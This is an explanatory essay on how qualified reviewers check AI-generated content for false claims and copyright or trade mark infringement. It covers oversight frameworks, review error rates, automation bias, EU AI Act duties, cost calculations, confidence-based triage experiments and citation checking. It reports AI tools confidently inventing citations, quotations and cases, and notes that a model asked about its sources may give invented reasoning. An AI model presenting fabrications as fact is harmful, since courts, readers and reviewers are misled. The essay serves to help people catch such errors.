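# Expert Review of AI-Generated Content for Accuracy and Intellectual-Property Infringement

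## What expert validation is and what it must catch

Expert validation is the review of an AI output by a person qualified in its subject, who can approve, correct or reject it before use. Organisations that publish, file or sell AI-generated text, images, music or code often rely on it to find false statements and copying that infringes someone else's rights. Few people are equipped to find both, because the first takes knowledge of the subject and access to good sources, while the second takes knowledge of the law and some way of discovering which existing works the output resembles.

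Suppose a cheese shop asks a language model for a one-page brochure. The draft states that Gouda makes up 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption, and its closing slogan differs from a larger rival's by only two words. The slogan is hypothetical, but the statistic comes from a real advertisement. *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google’s Gemini AI contained a whopper* (Ivanova, 2025) describes a Google campaign in which the owner of Wisconsin Cheese Mart asks Gemini to describe Gouda. A travel blogger called the figure false. A Google executive replied that several websites carried it, but Google later removed it from the ad. A spokesperson said the AI had relied on a website that was wrong.

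An expert on the cheese trade would have questioned that sentence. Andrew Novakovic, an agricultural economist at Cornell University, thought Gouda was probably the most common single variety in world trade but almost certainly not the one people eat most. Someone who only searched the web for the number would have found it and accepted it. The economist knows that trade and consumption are different quantities, and that good global figures on cheese consumption are hard to find, so no precise percentage is safe. In the United States, that is reason enough to strike the sentence without proving it false, because the FTC, the federal agency that polices advertising, requires advertisers and their agencies to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they disseminate it.

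The slogan needs review by a trade mark lawyer, who would ask whether the rival has registered its slogan, for which goods, and whether shoppers might mistake one company's brochure for the other's. The slogan's truth hardly matters here. But the lawyer first has to learn that the rival's slogan exists, and nothing in the brochure indicates that it does.

The Gouda passage may also have been copied. The technology site Futurism, following up a report in The Verge, noted that archived pages show the same description on the shop's website since at least 2020. Either Gemini did not write the text in the ad, or it reproduced the old text word for word. The shop was reusing its own description, so the copying probably harmed nobody. But if the description had come from a competitor's site, an economist who corrected only the statistic would still have approved copied text.

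### What makes a review expert validation

Researchers usually treat expert validation as one part of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It distinguishes two kinds. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or overrides individual outputs before they do harm, such as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers monitor results in bulk and redesign or retrain the system. Compliance officers may add another layer by enforcing regulations and contracts. Expert validation is real-time oversight by a qualified person, even when the review takes a week.

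Whether a reviewer is qualified depends on what they are reviewing. The economist is an expert on the statistic but an ordinary reader of the slogan. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives the usual reason for choosing domain experts, which is that they have the background to judge whether an output is accurate. It also mentions overseers trained to detect AI failures in general. The paper adopts four conditions for any overseer to be effective: control over what happens to the output (causal power), enough understanding of the situation (epistemic access), self-control, and the will to do the job attentively (fitting intentions).

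These conditions rule out much of what organisations might count as expert review. A lawyer who may comment on the brochure but cannot hold it back lacks causal power, and one who receives it ten minutes before printing has the formal power to hold it back but no time to understand its contents. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do so.

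*Human-in-the-loop*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, compares AI's role in some legal work to that of a junior team member, who can draft and summarise but whose work experienced practitioners must review and validate. The comparison is a sensible guide to who should sign off, but a poorer one to how they should check. A supervisor can ask a junior where a case came from and usually get a usable answer, but a model may respond with invented reasoning or citations. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this risk in its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The reviewer therefore has to check the source instead of relying on the model's answers.

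Ordinary users can catch some of the same errors as experts through spot checks. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs*, a guide to tools such as Copilot Chat, tells users to verify names, dates, numbers, references to laws, quotations and citations against primary or authoritative sources, and to open the links. These checks can catch a dead link or a minister's misspelt name. The guide sends users to subject matter experts when an output seems biased. It also notes that the tools cannot guarantee originality, but its checklist covers facts, confidential information and bias, so a user who followed it faithfully could still release text that copies a rival's slogan.

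People also review AI outputs to train models, and this work can be confused with expert validation. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-annotation, in which an AI system suggests labels for thousands of documents and human annotators correct them. The labels become training data, so errors the annotators miss are carried into the next generation of models. Other raters score or rank a model's answers for the same purpose. These reviews change a model's future outputs on average, whereas a validator decides whether a particular brochure is printed. An organisation may later train a model on its validators' corrections, but the decision about the brochure has already been made by then.

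Automated filters are software that blocks or flags outputs based on a rule or score, for instance when a passage matches a stored text. They run on every output and are not affected by fatigue. Gaube and colleagues classify these tools as oversight technology, an optional support for the human overseer. A filter can show that nine words match, and the lawyer then judges what the match means.

### Truth and copying as separate questions

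NIST's list of twelve generative AI risks has separate entries for false content and intellectual property. This makes sense because accuracy and infringement reviews compare the output with different things.

A reviewer judges accuracy one claim at a time. A claim is the smallest statement in an output that can be true or false by itself. When the corrected Google ad calls Gouda a Dutch cheese and one of the most popular in the world, it makes two claims. The reviewer can check each claim against the facts or against a source, and the two checks may give different results. According to Google, the 50 to 60 percent figure matched a source but was false. Conversely, a summary of a contract may state something that is true of most contracts but does not appear in this one.

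The figure was an error but not a fabrication, which is a source, quotation, fact or event that the model invented, commonly called a hallucination. NIST prefers "confabulation" and uses it more broadly, for false content that a system presents with confidence, including content that contradicts itself or departs from the prompt. According to NIST, confabulation occurs because models approximate the statistical patterns of their training data, a process that produces both accurate and inaccurate sentences. It is especially likely in long answers to open-ended questions and in fields that demand expertise. Reviewers can't rely on the quality of the prose to identify false sentences.

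To judge infringement, the reviewer compares the output with other people's works, some of which the reviewer may never have seen. Copying can result from memorisation, in which a model retains training material closely enough to reproduce it. NIST notes that an output displaying copyrighted training material could infringe. A list of the training material would help, but NIST observes that most developers do not disclose their specific data sources, so the reviewer has to recognise a resemblance from memory or search for one. A resemblance may still be lawful, depending on what the output took and whether the law protects it.

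A search that finds nothing leads to opposite decisions in the two reviews. It makes sense for the economist to cut the cheese statistic if no support for it is found, but for the lawyer to release the shop's slogan if no similar one is found, because nobody can compare a phrase or a picture with everything ever published. An infringement reviewer therefore approves outputs that still carry some risk, which more searching can reduce but not remove.

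Corrections can also conflict, because an accuracy reviewer wants the text to stay close to the wording of a reliable source and an infringement reviewer wants it to move away. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, so an editor can usually keep the fact and rewrite the sentence. In a drug leaflet or a summary of a statute, though, a small change of wording can change the meaning, so the rewritten sentence must be checked again for accuracy.

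### The four results of a review

For each question the reviewer answers, an output is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either flags or accepts it, so there are four possible results. The table gives numbers for an illustrative batch of 1,000 claims, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Claim is wrong (50) | Claim is correct (950) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | Catch: 35 | False alarm: 38 |
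| **Reviewer accepts it** | Miss: 15 | Correct acceptance: 912 |

The error rate is the share of outputs or claims that are wrong before review, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The catch rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer flags. At a catch rate of 70%, the reviewer flags 35 errors and accepts the other 15, which are misses. A false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects or changes. A false-alarm rate of 4% affects 38 of the 950 correct claims. Beck and colleagues call misses undercorrection and false alarms overcorrection.

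If the reviewer repairs every error caught and does no damage elsewhere, the error rate falls from 5% to 1.5%. If each brochure holds 20 claims and errors fall on them independently, about 26% of brochures would still contain at least one false claim, down from about 64% before review. Assuming no damage is also optimistic, because human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies, as Gaube and colleagues point out. If the reviewer turned four of the 38 disturbed claims into false ones, the batch would end with 19 errors instead of 15.

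The reviewer wrongly flags only 4% of correct claims, but correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so more than half of the reviewer's 73 flags are false alarms. That share rises as drafts improve. With 5 errors in 1,000 claims, the same reviewer would catch three or four of them and raise about 40 false alarms.

A single score for "accuracy of review" doesn't show any of this. The reviewer in the table makes the right decision on 947 claims out of 1,000, while someone who approved the whole batch unread would be right on 950. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate have to be reported together, and they tend to rise and fall together. A stricter reviewer might catch 90% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 12%, missing 5 errors and flagging 114 correct claims. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a table of drug doses but may not be for a cheese brochure.

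Neither rate appears in an organisation's ordinary records. A manager can count the 73 flags, but not the 15 errors the reviewer missed, because nobody recorded them. To estimate the catch rate, someone has to plant known errors or have the same material checked again more thoroughly. The catch rate is even harder to estimate for infringement, because often only a court could say for certain which outputs infringe and so belong in the table's first column, and most never reach court.

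### Automation bias

Reviewers' habits also affect how many problems they catch. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, aviation researchers first described it, and later work documented it in medical decision support. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on studies ranging from simulated flight monitoring to nuclear-plant scenarios, the psychologist Linda Skitka separates two forms of the bias. People make omission errors when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make commission errors when they follow the aid's advice without verifying it, or despite contrary information from other sources.

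Both errors can occur when reviewing the brochure. A lawyer who runs the slogan through a matching tool, sees no warning and looks no further has made an omission error. An editor who keeps the Gouda figure despite having contrary trade data open on the next screen has made a commission error. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that generative models make the bias more likely, because fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves. The review calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. NIST also describes the opposite problem, in which experts are needlessly averse to AI; such reviewers would raise false alarms.

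In the batch of 1,000 claims, a reviewer whose catch rate fell from 70% to 40% would miss 30 errors instead of 15. The reviewer would also flag 58 claims instead of 73, and a manager who tracked only the number of flags might conclude that the drafts were improving.

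## Deciding which outputs need an expert

Expert review of every AI output is slow and expensive, so an organisation that produces many outputs has to choose which ones to send to an expert and which to release without expert review. A statute, a professional duty or a customer's contract may determine which outputs need review. Where none does, the organisation has to weigh the likelihood and harm of an error against the time and expense of expert review.

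### Cases that a rule decides

Article 14, one of two places where the European Union's AI Act deals with human review, applies to high-risk systems. This category covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It would usually include software that ranks job applicants, but not software that writes product brochures. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control.

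Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. One difficulty is that the Act's division of responsibility does not match the causes of the bias. The company that builds the system can add a warning or change the interface, but the organisation that uses it sets the reviewer's workload and deadlines.

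Article 14 does not bind anyone yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's listed high-risk areas, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, affects far more publishers. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. This duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The law therefore doesn't require publishers to hire an expert, because they can label the text as AI-generated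 instead of having it reviewed.

A publisher that wants to avoid the label needs a real human review. The European Commission's guidelines on the article (2026) describe this as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. A spell-check, an automated review or a quick approval from an editor who has not engaged with the content does not qualify. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after sign-off, the exemption lapses. The publisher must also make the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in its *EU AI Act update*, advises publishers to review their contracts with agencies, journalists and distributors so that the labelling duty falls on whoever makes the decisions.

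In the Commission's examples, a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council decision needs a label or a review, and so does a listed company's AI-edited report to investors. Advertising copy usually needs neither, but it may if it makes a claim about health, consumer safety or sustainability. The cheese shop could print its brochure unlabelled, but if it put the brochure online with a line saying that Gouda strengthens bones, it would probably have to label the text or have someone competent check it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

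The Commission's minimum concerns facts, so a publisher can earn the exemption without anyone checking for copying.

Lawyers have less choice, because no label excuses a false citation in a court filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it is supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the ordinary duty of competence to generative AI and lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. Macfarlanes takes a similar position, suggesting fixed checkpoints for first drafts and legal research but warning that a badly matched review can use up the time the tool saved. A law firm can decide to only glance at an AI summary of its own meeting notes, but a brief needs a proper check, and courts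 have caught lawyers citing cases that don't exist.

The clearest published rules on copying come from companies that buy creative work. Netflix issued guidance for its production partners in August 2025, according to Kidscreen's *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production* (2025). TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes it at length. Partners check their plans against five principles, one of which is that outputs must not substantially recreate identifiable features of material they don't own. If they can confirm all five, telling their Netflix contact may be enough. If the answer to any is "no" or "unsure", they must escalate before going ahead. Final deliverables, a performer's likeness, personal data and third-party intellectual property always need written approval. Netflix's examples include using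 AI to generate a second killer doll for *Squid Game* and a prompt that asks for a character with Meryl Streep's nose.

Treating "unsure" as a reason to escalate is sensible because it spares the art department a legal judgement. But a designer who has never seen an obscure illustrator's work won't be unsure when an AI-generated doll resembles it, and will confirm in good faith that the doll meets the principle. The parts of the rule that don't depend on recognising anything are more reliable, because a designer always knows what the prompt said and whether the picture will appear on screen.

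### When a review pays for itself

*AI's Lawyer in the Loop Conundrum*, by the marketing technology advisory firm Real Story Group, describes what happens when companies in regulated industries make a lawyer the default reviewer. The lawyer checks copyright, regulation, contracts and facts, so work is held up waiting for review, and legal fees can cancel the savings from using AI. The firm recommends leaving low-risk tasks to AI and keeping people for complex, high-stakes ones. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't include a way to distinguish between the two.

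A short calculation can. Suppose an output contains a harmful error with probability p, and that releasing the error would cost L. Without review, the expected loss is p·L. A reviewer with a catch rate of d lets through a share 1 − d of the errors, so the review saves p·d·L. The reviewer's time costs c. The reviewer also raises false alarms on a share f of the correct outputs, and each one costs k in rewriting and delay. Review pays when the saving exceeds both costs:

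p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·k

In this example, an output has a 2% chance of containing an error. A review costs $60, catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, at $100 per false alarm. Its expected cost is $60 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $100, or $64.90. Its expected saving is 0.02 × 0.7 × L, or 0.014 × L, where L is the loss from an uncaught error. The two are equal when L is about $4,600. If a mistake in the brochure would cost the cheese shop $800 in reprinting, the review saves an expected $11 and isn't worth $65. If it would bring a $50,000 claim, the review saves an expected $700. The calculation assumes that the reviewer repairs every error they catch at no further cost and introduces no new ones, so the real break-even is somewhat higher.

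The break-even loss depends heavily on the inputs. If a better model cuts the error probability to 0.5%, the loss has to exceed about $18,600 before the same review pays for itself. If the reviewer is tired or rushed and catches only 40% of errors, the break-even is about $8,100. False alarms hardly matter at $100 each, but they matter more when a reviewer's mistaken objection stops a finished advertising campaign. At $2,000 each, they raise the break-even to about $11,300.

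An organisation can often use a cheaper check instead of an expert. Suppose an ordinary employee spends $5 worth of time opening links and looking up names, catches 30% of errors, and raises false alarms at the same rate as the expert. That check pays for itself once L passes $1,650. The expert would catch another 40% of errors for another $55, which is worth paying once L reaches about $6,900. Between those two figures the employee is better value, so an organisation that compares the expert only with no review will send too many outputs to the expert.

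For factual errors, an organisation can put rough numbers into the formula. It can estimate p by having specialists check a few hundred past outputs, and get some idea of L from its records of corrections, refunds and complaints. Neither method works well for infringement. Specialists cannot reliably count the infringing outputs in a sample, because a search can miss the source. The probability also depends on what people ask for. An image model is far more likely to produce a recognisable character when the prompt describes one, so an average over all prompts is a poor guide to any particular job.

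The loss from infringement is even harder to estimate. Most owners of copied material probably never see the copy, and some who do will accept its removal. A few will sue, and what they can recover depends on the law and on how the organisation used the material. A few cases therefore account for most of the expected loss, and most organisations have never faced one.

A record without claims is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a publisher has released 1,000 AI-assisted illustrations and received no claims. At the 95% confidence level, that record is consistent with any claim rate from zero to about 0.3%. If a claim costs $100,000 and the reviewer catches 70% of infringing pictures, review saves an average of $210 per picture at a claim rate of 0.3%, but only $7 at 0.01%. The publisher therefore can't tell from its own data whether a $60 review is worth the money. This is a good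 reason for rules like Netflix's, which sort jobs by visible features and don't require an estimate of the claim rate.

### Using the model's confidence to sort

The formula gives every output in a batch the same error probability. If the AI system could flag its doubtful answers, people could concentrate on those. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; last revised August 2026) analyzes when this is a good idea and tests it on fact-checking.

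In their set-up, an AI system gives each statement a score x, the probability that the statement is true. The score has to be calibrated, which means, for example, that 80% of statements scored 0.8 are true. An automated checker calls a statement true if x is above 0.5 and false otherwise. Its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. At a score of 0.8 or 0.2 it is right 80% of the time, and at 0.5 it is right half the time.

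The method compares this with V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after learning that the AI scored it x. If V(x) is higher than both x and 1 − x, a person should decide. Otherwise the organisation does better by letting the AI's answer stand. V(x) already reflects how people respond to the score, including ignoring it or making less effort because of it, so nobody has to model their psychology. The method does assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given, not on how the organisation words it or chooses which cases to send them.

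A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the automated checker, since they could always copy its answer. If V(x) falls below the checker's accuracy, people are not giving the score enough weight.

The first stage of the experiment, in July 2024, measured V(x). The researchers recruited 1,501 American adults online and gave each 30 statements drawn from a database of some 42,000, about 65% of them true. Annotators had written the statements from Wikipedia text and tables. Participants saw the score from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and a link to a Google search. They used a slider to rate how likely each statement was to be true, and earned 35 cents for each correct classification plus a chance at another $20.

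People were right 73.5% of the time, and copying the AI would have given 73.3%. Despite the similar totals, people were much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the score was 0.5, they were right 62% of the time against the AI's 50%. When it was 0.81, they were right an estimated 79% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with the AI. Automation was more accurate whenever the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

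V(x) was also roughly convex (its curve sags between its ends), so people should see the exact score for any statement they decide. If half the statements score 0.4 and half score 0.6, people who know which is which will do at least as well on average as people who are told "0.5" for all of them. By contrast, earlier work had found settings in which a more precise AI signal made people so lazy that overall accuracy fell.

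In the second stage, held in September 2024, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The researchers had used results from the first stage to predict each policy's accuracy.

| Policy | Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure with automation | AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
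| No disclosure with automation | AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without individual scores | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Stoplight | People decide everything and see one of three broad scores | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Full disclosure without automation | People decide everything and see the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| No disclosure without automation | People decide everything without individual scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |

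The best policy let the AI decide statements where its confidence was high and sent the rest to people along with the score. It beat having people decide every statement with the score visible by 2.6 percentage points, and it beat full automation by 1.6. People and software both contributed, but mostly by handling different statements. Hiding the scores from people lowered the result by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A score near the middle of the range is of little use to a reviewer.

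The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own research. They were wrong about 16% of the statements they marked as certainly true and 29% of those they marked as certainly false. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the participants' distrust of the AI would have added 0.1. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, although participants also spent about 40% less time on statements when the AI was certain than when it was most uncertain.

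Because V(x) describes the people, the researchers could replace GPT-4o, now an old model, with a newer one without recruiting anyone. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web access, it classified 86.4% correctly on its own. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would improve accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Most of those statements lie near the edge of the uncertain range, where people are barely better than the model. A rule that people must always make the final call, with the score in front of them, would now lower accuracy on this task to 83.0%.

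Even the remaining 13.6% of errors overstates how often the model is wrong. The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database, and in 12 of them the database was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. The sample is small, but with so many doubtful cases, a gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence either way.

### How far the result carries over

The participants were members of the public and spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. An agricultural economist checking a sentence about cheese would presumably have a much higher V(x), especially where the AI was uncertain, so more cases would be worth sending to a person. It is less clear how experts would use the score. Agarwal and other colleagues found in an earlier study that professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings. An organisation copying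 the method has to measure V(x) for its own reviewers. It can do this by recording their decisions with the scores they saw and later establishing the right answers.

The items were also simpler than most of what experts review. Each was a single statement with two possible verdicts and an existing reference label. A legal memorandum can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the deciding case, and the model's confidence in what it wrote doesn't indicate whether it omitted anything.

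More importantly, the experiment counted every mistake equally and treated the reviewers' time as free. Including these costs can reverse the decision. Suppose the AI's confidence in a statement is 95%, well inside the range where the experiment favours automation, but an error would cost $10,000. With the reviewer from the earlier calculation, a review saves an expected $350 and costs about $65, so the expert should check the statement. A statement with a confidence of 50% may not be worth reviewing if it appears in an internal newsletter and nothing depends on it. The AI's confidence provides only an estimate of p, so the organisation still needs the other terms in the formula.

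European publishers have another reason to be cautious about skipping human review when an AI output has a high confidence rating. An article published without that review must be labelled as AI-generated if it informs the public on a matter of public interest.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Sorting by confidence only works if errors are concentrated among the low-confidence outputs. In the earlier batch of 1,000 claims with 50 errors, the reviewer catches 70% of the errors they see. Suppose the model assigns high confidence to 800 claims, which contain 20 of the errors. The reviewer reads the other 200 claims and catches 21 of their 30 errors. This cuts the reading by four-fifths, but the overall catch rate drops from 70% to 42%. If the high-confidence claims contain 40 of the errors instead, the same reviewer sees ten and catches seven, and the overall catch rate is 14%.

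In a cruder form of triage, the organisation uses no score and sends a question to an expert only when the model declines to answer it. How well this works depends on how often the model guesses instead of declining.

Suppose one model guesses on 60% of the questions it fails to answer correctly and declines the rest, while another guesses on only 5%. If only declined questions go to the expert, the expert would see 40% of the first model's failures and 95% of the second's. An expert who catches 70% of the failures they see would stop 28% of the first model's failures and about 67% of the second's. The first model might still be wrong less often overall, since a model that guesses more may also answer more questions correctly. But a triage rule built around the second model could fail badly if the organisation switched to the first.

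Relying on a numerical confidence score is better than relying on the model's "I don't know" answers, because the organisation can correct the score. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in that bin that were true. If statements scored at 99% are true 90% of the time, the organisation treats a score of 99% as 90%. With the costs used earlier, that correction lowers the break-even loss from about $9,300 to about $900, which can change whether the output needs expert review. The correction requires outputs that someone has checked for accuracy, including high-scoring ones. An organisation that sends experts only low-scoring outputs will have no checked high-scoring ones, so it should also send a random sample of those.

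Recalibration makes confidence scores accurate on average, but they can still be wrong for particular subjects. Outputs with a given score might be correct 90% of the time across a company's whole output but only half the time on world food statistics, where websites repeat one another's mistakes. Web access can increase a model's confidence in claims like the false Gouda figure. Calibrating each subject separately would help, but it requires a set of checked outputs for each one, which is harder to gather for rare subjects, and these are often the ones that need an expert.

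Confidence that a statement is true does not help find copied text, and it may mislead. A model can assign a high probability to every word of a memorised passage, and the passage may well be accurate, so a filter that releases confident, accurate text would release the copied passage. To decide which outputs a copyright or trade mark lawyer should see, an organisation has to look at how its staff made them and where they will appear. Reasons to send an output to a lawyer include a prompt that names an artist, a reference image from outside the company, and plans to print a slogan on every package.

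## Checking whether an output is true

Reading a draft carefully is a poor way to find its false statements. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) described a lawyer who received his co-counsel's briefs on the day they were due and read them from beginning to end. He checked none of the citations because none drew his attention. The briefs contained citations, quotations and statements of law that AI had invented, and the judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000, according to *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026).

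Checking the output one claim at a time is more dependable. The reviewer splits the output into claims, ranks them by how much an error would matter, confirms that each cited source exists, and opens the source to see whether it supports the claim. The reviewer then checks quotations, numbers and dates, looks for omissions, and rechecks any corrected text.

### A paragraph from a legal brief

Suppose a cheese company has removed one of its directors, Ms Hale, who wants it to pay her legal fees while she defends a lawsuit. Delaware lawyers call this advancement. A language model drafts the following paragraph for her brief:

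> The company's bylaws require it to pay a director's legal expenses "within 30 days of a written request." Ms Hale made her request on 3 March, and by 20 April, 48 days later, the company had paid nothing. Delaware courts enforce such promises strictly. *Marlow v. Castle Dairy Co.* (Del. Ch. 2014). They also recognise that directors' financial interests usually align with those of the companies they serve. *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* (Del. Ch. 2002). No Delaware court has excused a delay of this length.

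Ms Hale, her company and the *Marlow* case are invented for this example. *Perconti* is a real decision, and a lawyer cited it for much the same point in a real brief in January 2026.

### Splitting the text and ranking the claims

The paragraph has five sentences and two citations, but about 15 claims. The first sentence makes three: the company must pay directors' legal expenses, it has 30 days to do so, and the quoted words appear in the bylaws. Each citation adds two more, that the case exists and that it supports the sentence before it. Other claims are only implied, such as that Ms Hale made her request in writing and that the promise still covers a director the company has removed.

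Splitting a sentence into separate claims exposes false claims that appear alongside true ones. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees in the bylaws that the company must pay legal expenses may approve the whole sentence without checking the deadline it also gives. But a claim can be unclear on its own, so "such promises" has to become "promises to advance legal fees" before anyone can check it. Splitting also doesn't catch a paragraph whose sentences are all true but together give a false impression.

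The reviewer then ranks the claims by what would happen if they were false. The deadline and the date of the request come first, because if the company still has time to pay, Ms Hale has no grounds for complaint. The reviewer could check the sentence about directors' interests last, since it adds little to her argument.

Ranking the claims ensures that if time runs out, the unchecked ones are those that matter least. For a brochure, the reviewer might reasonably leave the lowest-ranked claims unchecked. But a lawyer has to check every citation, however marginal, because a fake one can do more damage than the weak argument it supports. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a federal court in Oregon that struck briefs containing fake citations and fined the lead lawyer $15,500 under a formula for fake citations and quotations. The court also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs'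 claims because the evidence suggested that one of them had taken part.

### Confirming that the source exists

To check *Marlow*, the reviewer searches a legal database for the parties' names, then checks that the court and year match. If the brief gave a volume and page number, the reviewer would look those up too, since a fabricated citation can point to a page where a different case begins. Asking the model whether the case is real does not replace these checks.

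The search for *Marlow* finds nothing. The case may be fabricated, but it's also possible that someone mistyped a real citation or that the database doesn't cover the court, so the reviewer checks a second database and the court's own website before treating the case as fabricated. Even if the case is fabricated, the sentence that cites it may be true. In a Mississippi case with fake citations on both sides, one lawyer maintained that existing law still supported her arguments. A reviewer who agrees with the sentence has to find a real case to support it.

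Checking that a citation exists takes little time. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana (2025) noted that it had found the nonexistent citation in a plaintiff's brief even though it ruled on the motion in less time than the plaintiff's lawyer had to draft the brief. Lawyers need to check citations even when they come from a reputable research tool. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that eight fake citations in a Pennsylvania motion came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

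*AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes a study published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing healthcare AI at Columbia University's School of Nursing, and his colleagues applied an existence check to the 97 million citations in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, an online archive. They found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers, or roughly one in every 24,000 citations.

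| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The steep rise in fabricated references began in 2024, shortly after AI tools became common in research, though Topaz doesn't attribute every one to AI. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fake references among several dozen, which suggests that the authors hadn't noticed them. Spot checks would usually miss them too. If one reference in a list of 40 is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it. By the time of the audit by Topaz's team, publishers had retracted 1.6% of the affected papers.

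These rates cover only sources that don't exist, so the 4,000 would not include a reference to a real trial that found the opposite of what the paper says.

### Opening the source

A lawyer used AI to revise a brief that cited *Perconti* for the principle that the interests of fiduciaries, such as directors, almost always align with those of the organisations they serve. The citation passes the existence check because the case is in the databases and the name, court and year are correct. But according to Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, *Perconti* doesn't contain that principle and concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit (*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will, 2026).

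Ms Hale's reviewer can discover this only by reading the decision. Searching it for "aligned" or "interests" might find a passage that looks close enough, but the reviewer has to read enough around it to know whether it states the court's view. A judge may be summarising one side's argument before rejecting it, or writing in dissent. The reviewer should also check whether a later ruling reversed the decision. In this case the reviewer cuts the sentence, because nothing in *Perconti* supports it and the brief doesn't need it.

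Some courts already check separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. In *Dorsey v. Jones*, Wright (2025) ordered a certificate for AI-generated text in court filings. The certificate must confirm that a human has reviewed the text, that every citation is accurate, and that each authority supports the point it is cited for.

A source can support a claim and still be wrong, like the websites that gave the Gouda figure. Even court orders can contain fabrications. In October 2026, a federal appeals court vacated a Mississippi judge's injunction against a state law restricting diversity programmes and gave the case to another judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the judge's orders contained fabricated parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case. The appeals court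 blamed the judge's careless use of AI tools, according to Law360's *'Grave Errors'*. A lawyer who cited one of those orders and described it accurately would have passed both checks so far. To find the problem, the lawyer would have had to look up the cases cited in the order.

### Quotations, numbers and dates

A reviewer can check a quotation by searching the source for its exact words. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut found that a brief attributed several AI-generated quotations to authorities that didn't contain them, including a real decision, *Pineda v. Frisolino*. Bove reports that *The New York Times* found more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*. The book had a foreword by a Nobel laureate and praise from prominent journalists, but these don't show that anyone looked up the quotations.

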